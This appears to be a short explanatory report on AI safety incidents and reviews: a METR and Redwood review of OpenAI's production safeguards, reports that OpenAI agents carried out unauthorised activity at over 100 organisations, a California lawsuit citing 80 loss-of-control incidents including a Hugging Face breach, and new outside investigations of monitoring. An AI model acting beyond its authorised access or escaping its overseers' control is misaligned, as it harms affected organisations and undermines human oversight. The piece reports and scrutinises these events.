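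OpenAI says it has patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood haven't verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood weren't free to disclose independently what it removed. They expect more openness in future reviews. Secrecy about an unpatched weakness is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from judging how serious the findings were.

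The published accounts probably cover a small part of what happened. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the first is the number of organisations OpenAI contacted and the second is an allegation in a lawsuit.

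Outside investigators should provide more evidence. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and employees for an investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine both alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it will be able to study the safeguards during the training they are meant to control.
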